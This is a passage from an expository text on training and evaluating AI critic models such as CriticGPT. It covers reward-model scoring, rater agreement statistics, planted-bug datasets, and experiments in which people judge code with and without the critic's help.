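The added amount cancels in every comparison between two critiques of the same program:

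$$r'(x,y_A) - r'(x,y_B) = r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)$$

Adding 10 to all four scores for `make_rows` would therefore leave all six losses in the earlier table unchanged. The reward model can thus score the best of four useless critiques for one prompt above the worst of four excellent ones for another without increasing the loss. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that human-written answers averaged zero, but a single shift for all prompts cannot correct a zero point that varies between prompts.

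The varying zero point does little harm to PPO, since the value function can learn what score to expect for each program and the advantage measures only the difference between the actual and expected scores. It does no harm when developers choose among several critiques of one answer. It becomes a problem if they use the scores to decide which of many programs most likely has a bug, or to discard every critique below a fixed score.

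Fitting the 1-to-7 ratings directly, instead of pairs, would normally set the zero point, but CriticGPT's overall rating is itself relative, so this wouldn't work. Another solution is to compare critiques of different programs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows this, but a rater would then have to understand two programs before choosing, and would lose the main benefit of a side-by-side comparison, which is that both critiques address the same code.

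In practice, the scores can still be useful across tasks. One network scores every critique, so what it learns about good critiques of one program will probably affect its scores for others. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this on chatbot answers rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Six reward models, three of them trained on pairs, each selected the top 30% of answers across 378 prompts. The selected answers had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Removing each prompt's typical score, estimated from separate answers to the same prompt, kept the order within every prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points, so the original scores contained information about differences between prompts.

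McAleese and colleagues found something similar when they used critiques' reward scores to prioritise tasks for review. Tasks with high-scoring critiques were more likely to have a real problem, and those critiques had fewer hallucinated bugs. Fixed cutoffs are less dependable than such rankings. For five of the six models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested, a cutoff that kept 30% of the answers in one part of a dataset kept 46% to 60% in a different dataset.

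## How far raters agree about critiques

If two raters would choose different critiques, the result of a comparison depends as much on the rater as on the critiques. Researchers check for this by having two or more people rate the same critiques and measuring how often they agree.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It can be high for uninteresting reasons, as a large set of ratings from scientific peer review shows. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. People wrote some of the criticisms and language models wrote the rest. For 27 papers, two scientists rated the criticisms separately, producing two sets of ratings for 908 criticisms.

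The scientists first judged whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated it as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the evidence for it was sufficient.

| Question | Criticisms with two ratings | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
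| How significant is it? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Kappa and AC1 both correct for the agreement that would occur by chance, using the same formula:

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means raters agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

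The two measures define chance differently. For Cohen's kappa, $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own proportions of answers but assigned them at random. The scientists called about 89% of the criticisms correct, so random labels in those proportions would match 80% of the time ($0.89^2 + 0.11^2$). Actual agreement of 86% is only a little better, so kappa is low.

Gwet's AC1 assumes that people who give nearly everything the same label are probably not guessing. With two possible answers, the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of labels that went to one of them. Here $p_e$ is 20% instead of 80%, so the same 86% agreement looks excellent.

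Kim and colleagues treat AC1 as their main measure because kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, if one answer is much more common than the others. By the usual verbal labels, agreement on correctness is "almost perfect" by AC1 but "fair" by kappa. The choice of measure also affects which question seems harder, since agreement is much higher on correctness than on significance by AC1 but almost the same on both by kappa.

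The underlying counts are more informative than either measure. Both scientists called 743 criticisms correct, since only those criticisms received two ratings for significance. Agreement of 85.8% means that they gave the same answer for 779 criticisms, so they both rejected 36. They split on another 129, which means that both rejected only 36 of the 165 criticisms that at least one of them rejected.

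So the scientists mostly agreed on which criticisms were sound, but often disagreed about which ones were wrong. Anyone training a critic to avoid false claims needs raters to agree on the wrong ones, and "almost perfect" overstates the agreement there. The scientists agreed more often when rejecting criticisms written by language models. Both rejected 25 of the 67 that at least one rejected, compared with 11 of 98 for criticisms written by people. One possible reason is that the models had to support each criticism with quotations, while the human reviewers wrote however they liked.

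Krippendorff's alpha is a third chance-corrected measure, and it suits graded scales:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole set. On a scale from 1 to 7, researchers can count ratings of 6 and 7 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 7. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. Like kappa, it can be low when almost all ratings are the same.

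### What agreement implies about accuracy

None of these measures shows how often raters are right, but a simple model gives an idea. Suppose that one of two critiques really is better, and that each rater independently picks it with probability $p$. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $A$ is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Solving for $p$, on the assumption that raters do better than chance, gives

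$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

| Agreement between two raters | Chance that one rater picks the better critique |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 66% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 95% |

Raters who agree only 55% of the time may still be right two times out of three. A developer can learn from such raters by collecting more comparisons. To estimate with the same precision how often one critic beats another, the developer would need about six times as many comparisons at 55% agreement as at 80%.

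More data doesn't remove every effect of the noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that has learned these choices perfectly will score the better critique $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ higher than the worse one, where $p$ is the chance that a rater picks the better critique. That gap is 2.06 when two raters agree 80% of the time, but only 0.65 when they agree 55% of the time. In the earlier example of a 300-token critique, the penalty for drifting from the starting model was 0.57, which would cancel most of the smaller gap. The developer could lower the penalty, but the critic might then drift towards text that the reward model misjudges.

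The noise model overestimates raters' accuracy if some pairs are easier than others. Raters who are always right about a fifth of the pairs and guess on the rest will also agree 60% of the time, but they pick the better critique only 60% of the time, not 72%. Raters may also make the same mistakes. For example, two raters who are both swayed by confident prose will agree on a confident critique however bad it is.

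The model also assumes that one critique is better for everybody. If half the raters firmly prefer short critiques and the other half firmly prefer thorough ones, two raters picked at random will agree half the time, and a reader would conclude from the table that they are guessing.

### Agreement about critiques of code

McAleese and colleagues measured agreement among the CriticGPT raters in two ways. They report both as bar charts without printed values, so only the broad pattern is clear.

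The researchers first calculated Krippendorff's alpha for individual items on the rating form, using critiques of code with inserted bugs. Raters agreed much more about whether a critique included the reference bug than about whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or contained a hallucinated bug. The researchers attributed this to the question about the reference bug being more objective.

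For example, the function `make_rows` returns the same list `n` times. Checking whether a critique mentions this bug is easier than the other judgments because the rater already has a description of it. To judge comprehensiveness, the rater has to know every severe problem in the code. To rule out hallucinated bugs, they have to check every claim, and to identify nitpicks, they have to decide which problems are too small to mention.

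The second measure was how often two raters gave the same critique in a pair the higher overall rating. Agreement was low on critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code answers that had received low ratings, for which raters had no bug description. It was significantly higher on critiques of code with inserted bugs, for which raters had a description of the bug.

The two sets differ in more than the description. Inserted bugs are more severe on average than those raters had caught in ordinary answers, so a critique that finds an inserted bug may be more clearly better than one that misses it. Raters who had a description also had to say whether each critique mentioned the bug, which may have led them to give this more weight in the overall rating. The paper does not report a cleaner test in which raters see the same critiques with and without the description.

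The treatment of ties also affects the figures. Raters could give two critiques the same overall rating, and the researchers then picked a winner at random. A pair in which at least one rater declared a tie will therefore count as agreement half the time. If $t$ is the share of such pairs and $a$ is the agreement on all the others, the reported figure will be about

$$(1 - t)\,a + \frac{t}{2}$$

If 30% of pairs were ties and raters agreed on 80% of the rest, the reported agreement would be 71%. This figure leaves out some real agreement, because when two raters both call the critiques equal, a coin toss decides whether they count as agreeing. Ties may be more common for ordinary answers, where often neither critique finds anything serious. In that case, part of the difference between the two sets would come from the coin tosses. The paper does not give the number of ties.

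Higher agreement also doesn't prove that raters chose the better critique. A description of a bug draws every rater's attention to that bug. If the code contains a worse bug that nobody has noticed, raters may unanimously prefer a critique that misses it.

### Four reasons for planting bugs

McAleese and colleagues planted bugs in code before collecting comparisons, although using only unedited code would have been simpler and closer to how people use ChatGPT. One reason was that many answers have no severe problems, and comparing critiques of such answers is less useful for training. The other three reasons are the weaknesses of comparison described earlier: style sways raters, obscure claims are hard to check, and raters may overlook a problem that a critique has missed.

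One published sample of CriticGPT's output is a good example of an obscure claim. The critic reviewed a short encryption program and warned that its import statement could cause a conflict with an outdated, insecure library. It also warned that the program ignored an authentication tag, which would have shown whether somebody had altered the message. The caption states that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug but doesn't identify which. A programmer who has never used these libraries would have to read their documentation to find out, and a rater in a hurry might guess instead.

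Planting a bug ensures that there is something serious to find, but it doesn't help raters check the critique's other claims. A rater who knows about the shared list in `make_rows` still has to test whether the function crashes when `n` is zero.

Style is harder to deal with because it doesn't necessarily make raters disagree. If they all like a confident tone, agreement will be high for a bad reason. Raters have a more important reason to prefer one critique when only that critique catches a known bug, but they can still choose based on style when both catch it.

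The researchers created known errors by editing ChatGPT's answers, rather than taking them from an existing collection of buggy programs, because the edited code stays similar to what a language model writes. When they left the edited code out of training, the critics performed much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect that low agreement among raters was the cause.

### Critiques of philosophical arguments

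McAleese and colleagues chose code partly because it is easier to tell whether a problem in code is real. In many other subjects nobody can plant an error, because nobody knows the right answer. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) covered difficult subjects of this kind, such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind, in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They expected people to agree more easily on whether a critique damages an argument than on whether the argument's conclusion is true.

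The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 texts, which the researchers call positions. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

| Scale | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
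| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can tell what the critique argues |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to its argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique concentrates on one problem |
| Overall | How good the critique is, starting from strength times centrality |

One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

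According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what somebody believes, and such a report can be true whatever Bertie ought to do. Three raters gave the critique 1.00 for centrality, since its target is central to the argument, but 0.00, 0.00 and 0.10 for strength. Their overall scores were 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05.

A better critique is that the second premise implies a moral claim. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including her moral ones, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00 overall. The two critiques are easy to confuse because the objection in both is that a premise contains a hidden "ought". Claude Opus 4, a language model from Anthropic, gave the mistaken one 0.9 overall. The raters agreed almost completely without an answer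 key.

#### Multiplying strength by centrality

Raters found it much harder to agree on strength and centrality separately, because a critique rarely states exactly which claim it is attacking. Another position is that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is good partly because it lets voters be honest instead of strategic. A critique of this position describes a voter who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose, she should vote only for A, even though she approves of B too.

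This critique could be a strong attack on a minor claim, that approval voting frees people from thinking strategically. It could also be a weaker attack on a more important claim, that approval voting is a good system. Four raters scored it as follows:

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Strength × centrality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
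| C | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The strength scores differ by up to 0.39, but the products differ by only up to 0.13. Raters A and B seem to disagree sharply about strength, yet they nearly agree on how much the critique damages the position. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product when they compare raters or score models. A product of 0.25 means the critique refutes a quarter of the position.

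The product of centrality and strength is also useful because it normally stays the same when a critique adds a bad argument. Suppose a position depends equally on two claims and a critique refutes one of them. The critique's centrality is 0.5 and its strength is 1, so the product is 0.5. If the critique also attacks the other claim and fails, centrality rises to 1 and strength falls to 0.5, so the product is still 0.5. The failed attack lowers the correctness score instead. CriticGPT's form separates found bugs from false claims in a similar way.

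#### Agreement before and after discussion

Cooper and colleagues tested agreement on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all the critiques and two others rated some. They rated without seeing each other's scores, then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were instructed to change a score only because of an argument about the critique, not because others disagreed.

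The researchers measured how far each person's scores were from the group's final average, giving the overall score half the weight. Depending on the rater, the average difference was between 0.081 and 0.127 before discussion and between 0.058 and 0.069 afterwards. Discussion reduced most large disagreements to 0.3 or less between any two raters. The raters came to agree closely about the strength of one critique although they held opposite views on its conclusion.

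Much of the initial disagreement may have been oversight. Emery Cooper, who rated nearly the whole dataset, rechecked most of her scores before the discussion, and her difference from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see ratings from language models as she rechecked, but felt that they helped little compared with taking a second look. She had made some of her first ratings with earlier versions of the rubric, so part of the improvement may come from better instructions.

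Raters also seem to agree better on the order of critiques than on exact scores. The researchers calculated a penalty for putting two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, which is larger when the two are far apart in quality. Initial ratings scored between 0.007 and 0.024, compared with 0.173 for random ratings on the full dataset. The researchers warn that the test set is too small for firm conclusions. The result is still encouraging for training on comparisons, since a reward model fitted to pairs needs only the order.

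These results probably show what raters can achieve under very good conditions. Most of the raters had helped create the dataset, they knew the subjects well, and they could spend hours on a few dozen critiques. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more. The final average is only a consensus, so it would include any mistake the whole group made.

### Ratings of whole peer reviews

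Rating a whole peer review of a scientific paper is closer to the CriticGPT task than rating a single criticism, because a review is a long critique. In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), experts re-rated 30 reviews from machine learning conferences, following guidelines from an earlier project. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.46 for overall quality, 0.18 for comprehensiveness, and slightly below zero for factuality, which is no better than chance. The listed values for the 12 specific qualities on the form average about zero.

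It is surprising that specific questions did not produce more agreement than a vague overall judgment. The CriticGPT item that raters agreed on named the bug to look for. Words like "comprehensive" and "fair" divide a judgment into parts, but raters still have to decide how to judge each part.

Kuznetsov and colleagues then wrote new guidelines with examples for each score. They replaced comprehensiveness with "substantiveness", which depends on how many of four topics the review discusses: contributions and novelty, methodology, evaluation, and presentation. A review gets 5 if it covers all four sufficiently and 1 if it covers one or none. Alpha was 0.62 for substantiveness, 0.53 for whether authors could act on the comments, and 0.49 for whether the comments referred to identifiable parts of the paper.

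The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Two of the raters had drafted the guidelines and refined them by discussing the same 30 reviews on which the researchers measured agreement. A fair test would use new reviews and raters who had seen only the written instructions.

The new scale also measures something different. Under the guidelines, raters should ignore whether the discussion of a topic is specific, so a review can get full marks for substantiveness while missing the paper's worst flaw. CriticGPT's comprehensiveness item covers that kind of omission. Developers could get more reliable ratings by replacing the item with a list of topics, such as security, performance and error handling, but a critic trained on such a list might learn to mention every topic without finding more bugs.

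### Sources of disagreement

Low agreement can have several causes that call for different remedies. Careless mistakes are the easiest to fix. Raters can check their work, or developers can collect more ratings so that independent mistakes cancel out. In the study by Cooper and colleagues, large disagreements about correctness often arose because a rater had misjudged at a glance what proportion of the claims were true, and raters usually resolved these disagreements quickly.

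Raters may also disagree because the critique or the form is vaguely worded. Suppose a critique of `make_rows` warns of "unexpected behaviour when rows are modified". One rater may give it credit for finding the shared list, while another may say it only hints at the problem. Cooper and colleagues found that differing interpretations were perhaps the biggest source of hard-to-resolve disagreements. Critiques from language models were especially difficult because they sometimes made a correct point and then went on to show no understanding of it.

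Vague instructions have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues asked in a single question whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated, so a scientist who thought a criticism was correct but unclear had to decide which mattered more. They also held no training session beforehand. Some of the 129 split decisions may therefore have arisen because scientists read the question differently, rather than because they disagreed about the science.

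Missing expertise is harder to detect because it doesn't always lower agreement. Raters often disagree when they know they are guessing, but not when they share a misconception, and adding raters with the same gap in their knowledge doesn't help. The CriticGPT raters reported a median of five years' experience with Python. McAleese and colleagues looked at critiques these raters had written and found that some lacked necessary knowledge, for example of particular libraries. Specialists or a description of the bug can supply the missing knowledge.

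Raters who understand everything can still disagree because their values differ. One position in the philosophical dataset holds that only interference by other people can make someone unfree, so poverty doesn't reduce freedom. A critique compares a person born without legs with one whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it would be odd to call only the first free to walk. Four raters gave this critique overall scores between 0.35 and 0.78, and discussion didn't settle their disagreement because they differed on how compelling they found the comparison. Raters of code critiques can similarly disagree about whether a false alarm is worse than a missed bug. More ratings can show how common each view is, but somebody still has to decide which one the critic should follow.

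McAleese and colleagues attribute the low agreement on ordinary answers to subjective differences in how raters see a critique's quality or relevance, which would suggest that raters have different values. Raters' lack of knowledge would explain the results at least as well. Raters agreed more when they had a description of the bug, which gave them information without changing their values. However, the inserted bugs may also have made the better critique so obvious that differences in values stopped mattering. Asking the same raters to judge the same pairs again some weeks later would help separate the explanations. Raters with firm but different values should repeat their choices, while those who were guessing should often contradict themselves.

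## Experiments on critics trained this way

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT in 2024, mostly by asking raters to compare its critiques with critiques from people and from ChatGPT. CriticGPT won most of these comparisons. But in the one experiment that measured whether people judged code correctly, critiques did not significantly help.

### Test sets and reviewers

The researchers used two test sets of questions to ChatGPT and its answers. They kept only answers in which at least half the lines were Python, and tested critics on the largest block of code in each.

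- **Inserted bugs** are errors that raters planted in ChatGPT's code and then described, as they did for most of the training data. The researchers held these programs back from training.
- **Detected bugs** are ChatGPT's own errors. An earlier rater had given each of these answers a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

Raters who compared critiques from either set saw a description of the known bug.

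The human critiques came from the same pool of people who rate ChatGPT's answers. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code, look things up in manuals and decline tasks. They declined only 4% of tasks, typically because a task was broken or not in English.

The reviewers are a fair sample of the people OpenAI employed for this work, but they are not the best programmers available. McAleese and colleagues think it is "surely possible" to find people who would beat the models. They attribute the reviewers' weaker results mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in specialised knowledge, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Short reviews may reflect effort or habit more than ability, so the reviewers might have done better if they had been told to write as many comments as the critic.

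The results cover two versions of CriticGPT, and findings for one don't automatically apply to the other. The simpler version, called "RL only", is trained with reinforcement learning and writes a single critique. The main version adds a search, in which it writes 28 candidate critiques for each answer and picks the one with the highest reward-model score plus a bonus for each comment. With the usual bonus, the chosen critique has about four comments.

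### Win rates

On detected bugs, the main version of CriticGPT beat both people and ChatGPT in a little over 60% of comparisons. The 95% intervals in this table are approximations calculated from the published 69% intervals:

| Comparison on detected bugs | Win rate | 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against people | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 58–67% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 57–69% |
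| People with CriticGPT against people alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 56–65% |

A 69% interval extends about one standard error to each side of the estimate, so about three in ten such intervals miss the true value. The usual 95% interval is nearly twice as wide. With 95% intervals, all three results are still clearly above 50%, but they are too close together to rank with confidence. In particular, we can't tell from the table whether people with CriticGPT write better critiques than CriticGPT alone.

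The margin was much larger on inserted bugs, where model critiques beat human ones more than 80% of the time. An 80% win rate is a lead of about 240 Elo points, while 62.8% is a lead of about 90. CriticGPT and unmodified ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did, and CriticGPT caught the most. The paper shows these catch rates only in a bar chart, without exact values.

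Several differences between the test sets help explain the gap. One is that every detected bug had already been obvious enough for one person to catch. Suppose half of all bugs are easy, with a 90% chance that any given reviewer catches them, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A reviewer will catch 50% of all bugs on average. But 90% of the bugs a first reviewer catches will be easy, so a second reviewer will catch, on average, 82% of the bugs the first one caught. The detected set therefore gives people an advantage they would not have on a random sample of ChatGPT's errors. The ratings fit this explanation, since human critiques of detected bugs counted as comprehensive more often than human critiques of inserted bugs.

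Inserted bugs are also more severe on average, so catching one probably affects a critique's overall rating more. CriticGPT had trained mostly on programs with inserted bugs. The RL-only version did relatively better on inserted bugs than on detected ones, because it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among inserted bugs.

Raters checked that an existing critic missed each planted bug at least once in three attempts. This filter works against the models, but only mildly, because a bug that the critic catches 80% of the time still has a 49% chance of passing ($1 - 0.8^3$). It may have hurt ChatGPT more than CriticGPT, because raters tested many of the bugs against ChatGPT itself and others only against an early CriticGPT. That is a reason to give more weight to the comparison with ChatGPT on detected bugs, where no such filter applied.

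Another possible problem is that planted bugs might leave traces unrelated to the error, so that a model could locate a bug without understanding it. To check for this, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models did poorly and larger ones did steadily better, so the edits had no obvious signature. They then looked at the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, which suggests that they weren't relying on what the classifier had learned.

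### Model size and training data

A developer who wants a better critic could also use a larger model. To compare the two approaches, the researchers trained a series of models using from 0.01% to 100% of GPT-4's pre-training compute. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. At each size, they compared RL-only CriticGPT with ChatGPT on inserted bugs.

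Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's at every model size, and CriticGPT missed fewer bugs. Larger versions of ChatGPT also missed fewer bugs than smaller ones. Extending that trend, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT. CriticGPT needed less fine-tuning compute than the production ChatGPT, so on this test, training on critiques took far less compute than scaling up pre-training would have.

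McAleese and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. The largest model in the series was trained with as much compute as GPT-4, so the estimate depends on the trend continuing well beyond any model they tested. The estimate also covers only inserted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on. A similar estimate for detected bugs could be much lower.

The figure also does not predict how well later models would find errors, since pre-training is only one way to improve them. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) introduces a collection of long solutions whose errors experts have marked. It reports that frontier models already matched or exceeded conservative estimates of expert performance on most of its datasets. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged whether each reported error matched the experts' notes, so some of the scores may depend on how a model phrases its findings.

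The comparison with ChatGPT has a different problem, which makes CriticGPT look worse than it should. The production version was trained with far more data and compute than the research models. A loss to ChatGPT could therefore mean either that critique data is less useful or only that CriticGPT had less training.

To address this, the researchers trained a second ChatGPT with similar settings and for about as long as CriticGPT, on a subset of the usual chatbot comparisons. They chose the saved version that caught the most inserted bugs in a validation set, which should have helped it as a critic. RL-only CriticGPT still did better than this baseline on detected bugs, covering more of the real problems and raising fewer false or trivial ones. However, it could be less comprehensive than the production ChatGPT.

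This is the best evidence in the paper that the critique data helped. The two models started from the same checkpoint, had similar training, and differed mainly in what raters had compared. The test also used natural errors, so CriticGPT did not win just because it had been trained on the style of planted bugs. But the critique data differed from the chatbot data in several ways. It contained more buggy code, and CriticGPT was given only requests for critiques during this training. The comparison therefore supports the critique training as a whole but doesn't show how much the human rankings contributed.

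The reward model was useful even without reinforcement learning. When the researchers used it to choose among critiques by the production ChatGPT, with the same kind of search as for CriticGPT, ChatGPT caught more inserted bugs and wrote more comprehensive critiques of detected bugs. ChatGPT was still worse than CriticGPT at avoiding unnecessary or false claims.

### Training without planted bugs

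An experiment on the training data gives more direct evidence about the reward. The researchers trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unedited code. These critics did much worse on both test sets, even the one with detected bugs, which are natural errors and might seem closer to unedited code.

This result comes from automatic evaluations in which GPT-4 replaced the human raters, and the researchers presented no human ratings for these critics. GPT-4 is probably reliable at deciding whether a critique mentions a bug that GPT-4 has been told about. It is less clear that GPT-4 can judge whether a critique has missed a severe problem, since that requires finding the problem. The paper calls the drop severe but gives no numbers, so it's hard to say how large the errors in GPT-4's ratings would have to be to change the conclusion.

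McAleese and colleagues suspect that low agreement among raters was responsible, because it made the reward model worse. This is plausible, but the experiment changed several other things too:

- **Less critique data.** Unless the researchers collected replacements, removing the edited code more than halved the number of critique tasks.
- **Fewer serious bugs.** Many unedited answers have no severe problem. Even perfectly consistent raters could teach a critic little about finding bugs from code that has none.
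- **No gold critiques.** The reward model could no longer learn from raters' own bug descriptions what a correct and concise critique looks like.

A cleaner test would give all raters the same edited programs and critiques, but show the bug description to only half of them. If the reward model trained on the uninformed ratings produced a much worse critic, the difference would be due to the quality of the ratings. If both critics were about equally good, the benefit would have come mostly from having more buggy code.

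Whichever of these explanations is right, training data with planted bugs produced better critics at OpenAI's scale. Who plants the bugs may also matter. McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to do it, because the bugs that people plant differ from those that models make by accident. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a version of this in mathematics. A critic trained on errors that a model had inserted scored 49.0% on one accuracy measure, compared with 56.8% for a critic that first studied a correct reference solution. The model's errors were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables. This shows one risk of having models plant the errors, although the experiment did not involve human comparisons and its model was not trained to write subtle errors in the way McAleese and colleagues had suggested.

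As of October 2026, nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a replication of the CriticGPT experiments. An exact replication would be difficult because OpenAI trained CriticGPT on unreleased data from its production systems. Researchers have mostly built critics with other kinds of reward. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* criticizes human annotations like those used for CriticGPT as expensive and of uncertain quality. *DeepCritic* (2025) trains a critic of mathematical solutions with a reward of 1 for a correct final verdict and 0 otherwise.

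Human feedback has not disappeared from this research, but it can enter in other ways than a ranking of critiques. *EnGRICH* (2026) evaluates models that critique two answers and then choose between them. GPT-5.5 turns the feedback that people wrote about the answers into a checklist, then checks how many of a critique's claims match it. If a critique makes $a$ claims, the checklist has $h$ items and the matches add up to $M$, the score is

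$$F1 = \frac{2M}{a + h}$$

A critique that matches three of four items and makes five claims scores $6/9$, or 67%. Extra claims lower the score, which discourages long lists of guesses but also penalizes correct points that the human writer missed. These newer methods may well produce better critics, but they don't test whether rankings by people would again produce the gains that OpenAI reported.

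### People working with the critic

OpenAI wanted to give critics to the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, so the researchers also tested people working with CriticGPT. Each reviewer started with CriticGPT's critique already filled in and could keep, delete or edit each comment and add new ones.

Reviewers most often left comments unchanged or deleted those they disagreed with. They less often reworded comments or added new ones.

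Reviewers with CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive critiques than reviewers alone, on both test sets, but not more comprehensive ones than CriticGPT alone. Their critiques contained fewer hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unassisted reviewers. These results are consistent with reviewers removing false claims from CriticGPT's critiques but not adding problems it missed.

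Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) take a less favourable view in *Human-AI Complementarity*, writing that CriticGPT outperformed individual people but that teams of people and CriticGPT did no better than the model alone. This is correct for comprehensiveness, but it omits that the teams balanced finding problems and avoiding false ones better than CriticGPT alone did at any setting in the main study. For someone who has to act on a critique, that balance can matter more than finding one more bug.

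OpenAI's announcement overstates the result when it says that people with CriticGPT outperform people without help 60% of the time. The experiment behind this figure measured which critique a second person preferred, not how often the reviewer correctly judged the code.

The design also leaves unclear how much of the benefit came from people's own judgment. Seeing a finished critique can discourage someone from looking for other bugs, especially if it already lists four. Reviewers might have added more if they had been asked to write down their own findings before seeing the critique, though this would have slowed the work. McAleese and colleagues did not compare the two arrangements.

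### Answers that raters had called flawless

The largest practical demonstration tested CriticGPT on tasks outside its training. The researchers selected a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. RL-only CriticGPT wrote one critique of each answer. If the critique identified a problem, a person reviewed the answer with access to the critique.

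In 24% of these reviews, the person decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers that a first rater had called flawless.

It is tempting to conclude that the critic made people four times as likely to find an error, but the two groups of answers were not comparable. The 24% applies only to answers in which CriticGPT had claimed to find a problem, while the 6% applies to flawless-rated answers in general. Suppose that 1,000 answers include 60 that a second rater would mark down without help. If CriticGPT named a problem in 250 answers and those included all 60, then 24% of the selected answers would be bad enough to mark down even if nobody read a critique:

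$$\frac{60}{250} = 24\%$$

In this example, the critic is very good at choosing which answers people should check again, but its explanations add nothing. If it had instead named a problem in 500 answers, a rate of 24% would mean 120 downgrades, twice as many as the second raters would have made in the entire set. The comparison therefore depends on how many answers CriticGPT selected, which the researchers don't report.

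People in the two exercises also had different tasks. Those who saw a critique had to decide whether a specific claim was right and how much it mattered, while those who didn't had to find any problem themselves. Part of the increase could come from people accepting false claims, and OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems. A fair test would use only answers CriticGPT had selected, show the critique to half of the reviewers, and have specialists check the downgrades.

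The audit does provide good evidence for a more modest claim, that CriticGPT can help find data worth a second look. People confirmed hundreds of errors in data that had passed as flawless, even though CriticGPT had trained on code and most of these tasks were about other things. For this use, it doesn't matter much whether people found the errors because of how the data was selected or because of CriticGPT's explanations.

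### Tests with known answers

Raters' preferences between critiques are useful evidence when the raters know about a real bug, because they can see which critique mentions it. But the raters come from the same pool of people whose ratings trained the reward model. CriticGPT had learned to write what this pool prefers, while the human reviewers had no comparable training, so its wins partly show that the training met its objective.

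A critic's success at catching bugs does not show that a person who reads the critique will judge the code correctly, or that a chatbot trained on that person's judgments will write better code. McAleese and colleagues say that the ideal experiment would train chatbots on ratings made with and without critiques, then compare the results. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better chatbot. They acknowledged that this assumption could be wrong, because critics could introduce consistent new biases into the ratings while removing old ones.

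The researchers tested the first step, from critique to correct judgment, on competition programming problems. These come with test suites, so the researchers could establish which programs worked without asking anyone. They took a set of hard problems and sampled ChatGPT repeatedly on each until they had one program that passed the tests and one that failed. A critic wrote one critique of each program. People from the usual pool then had 20 minutes to pick the program that passed, either with the critiques or without them. They could not run the code.

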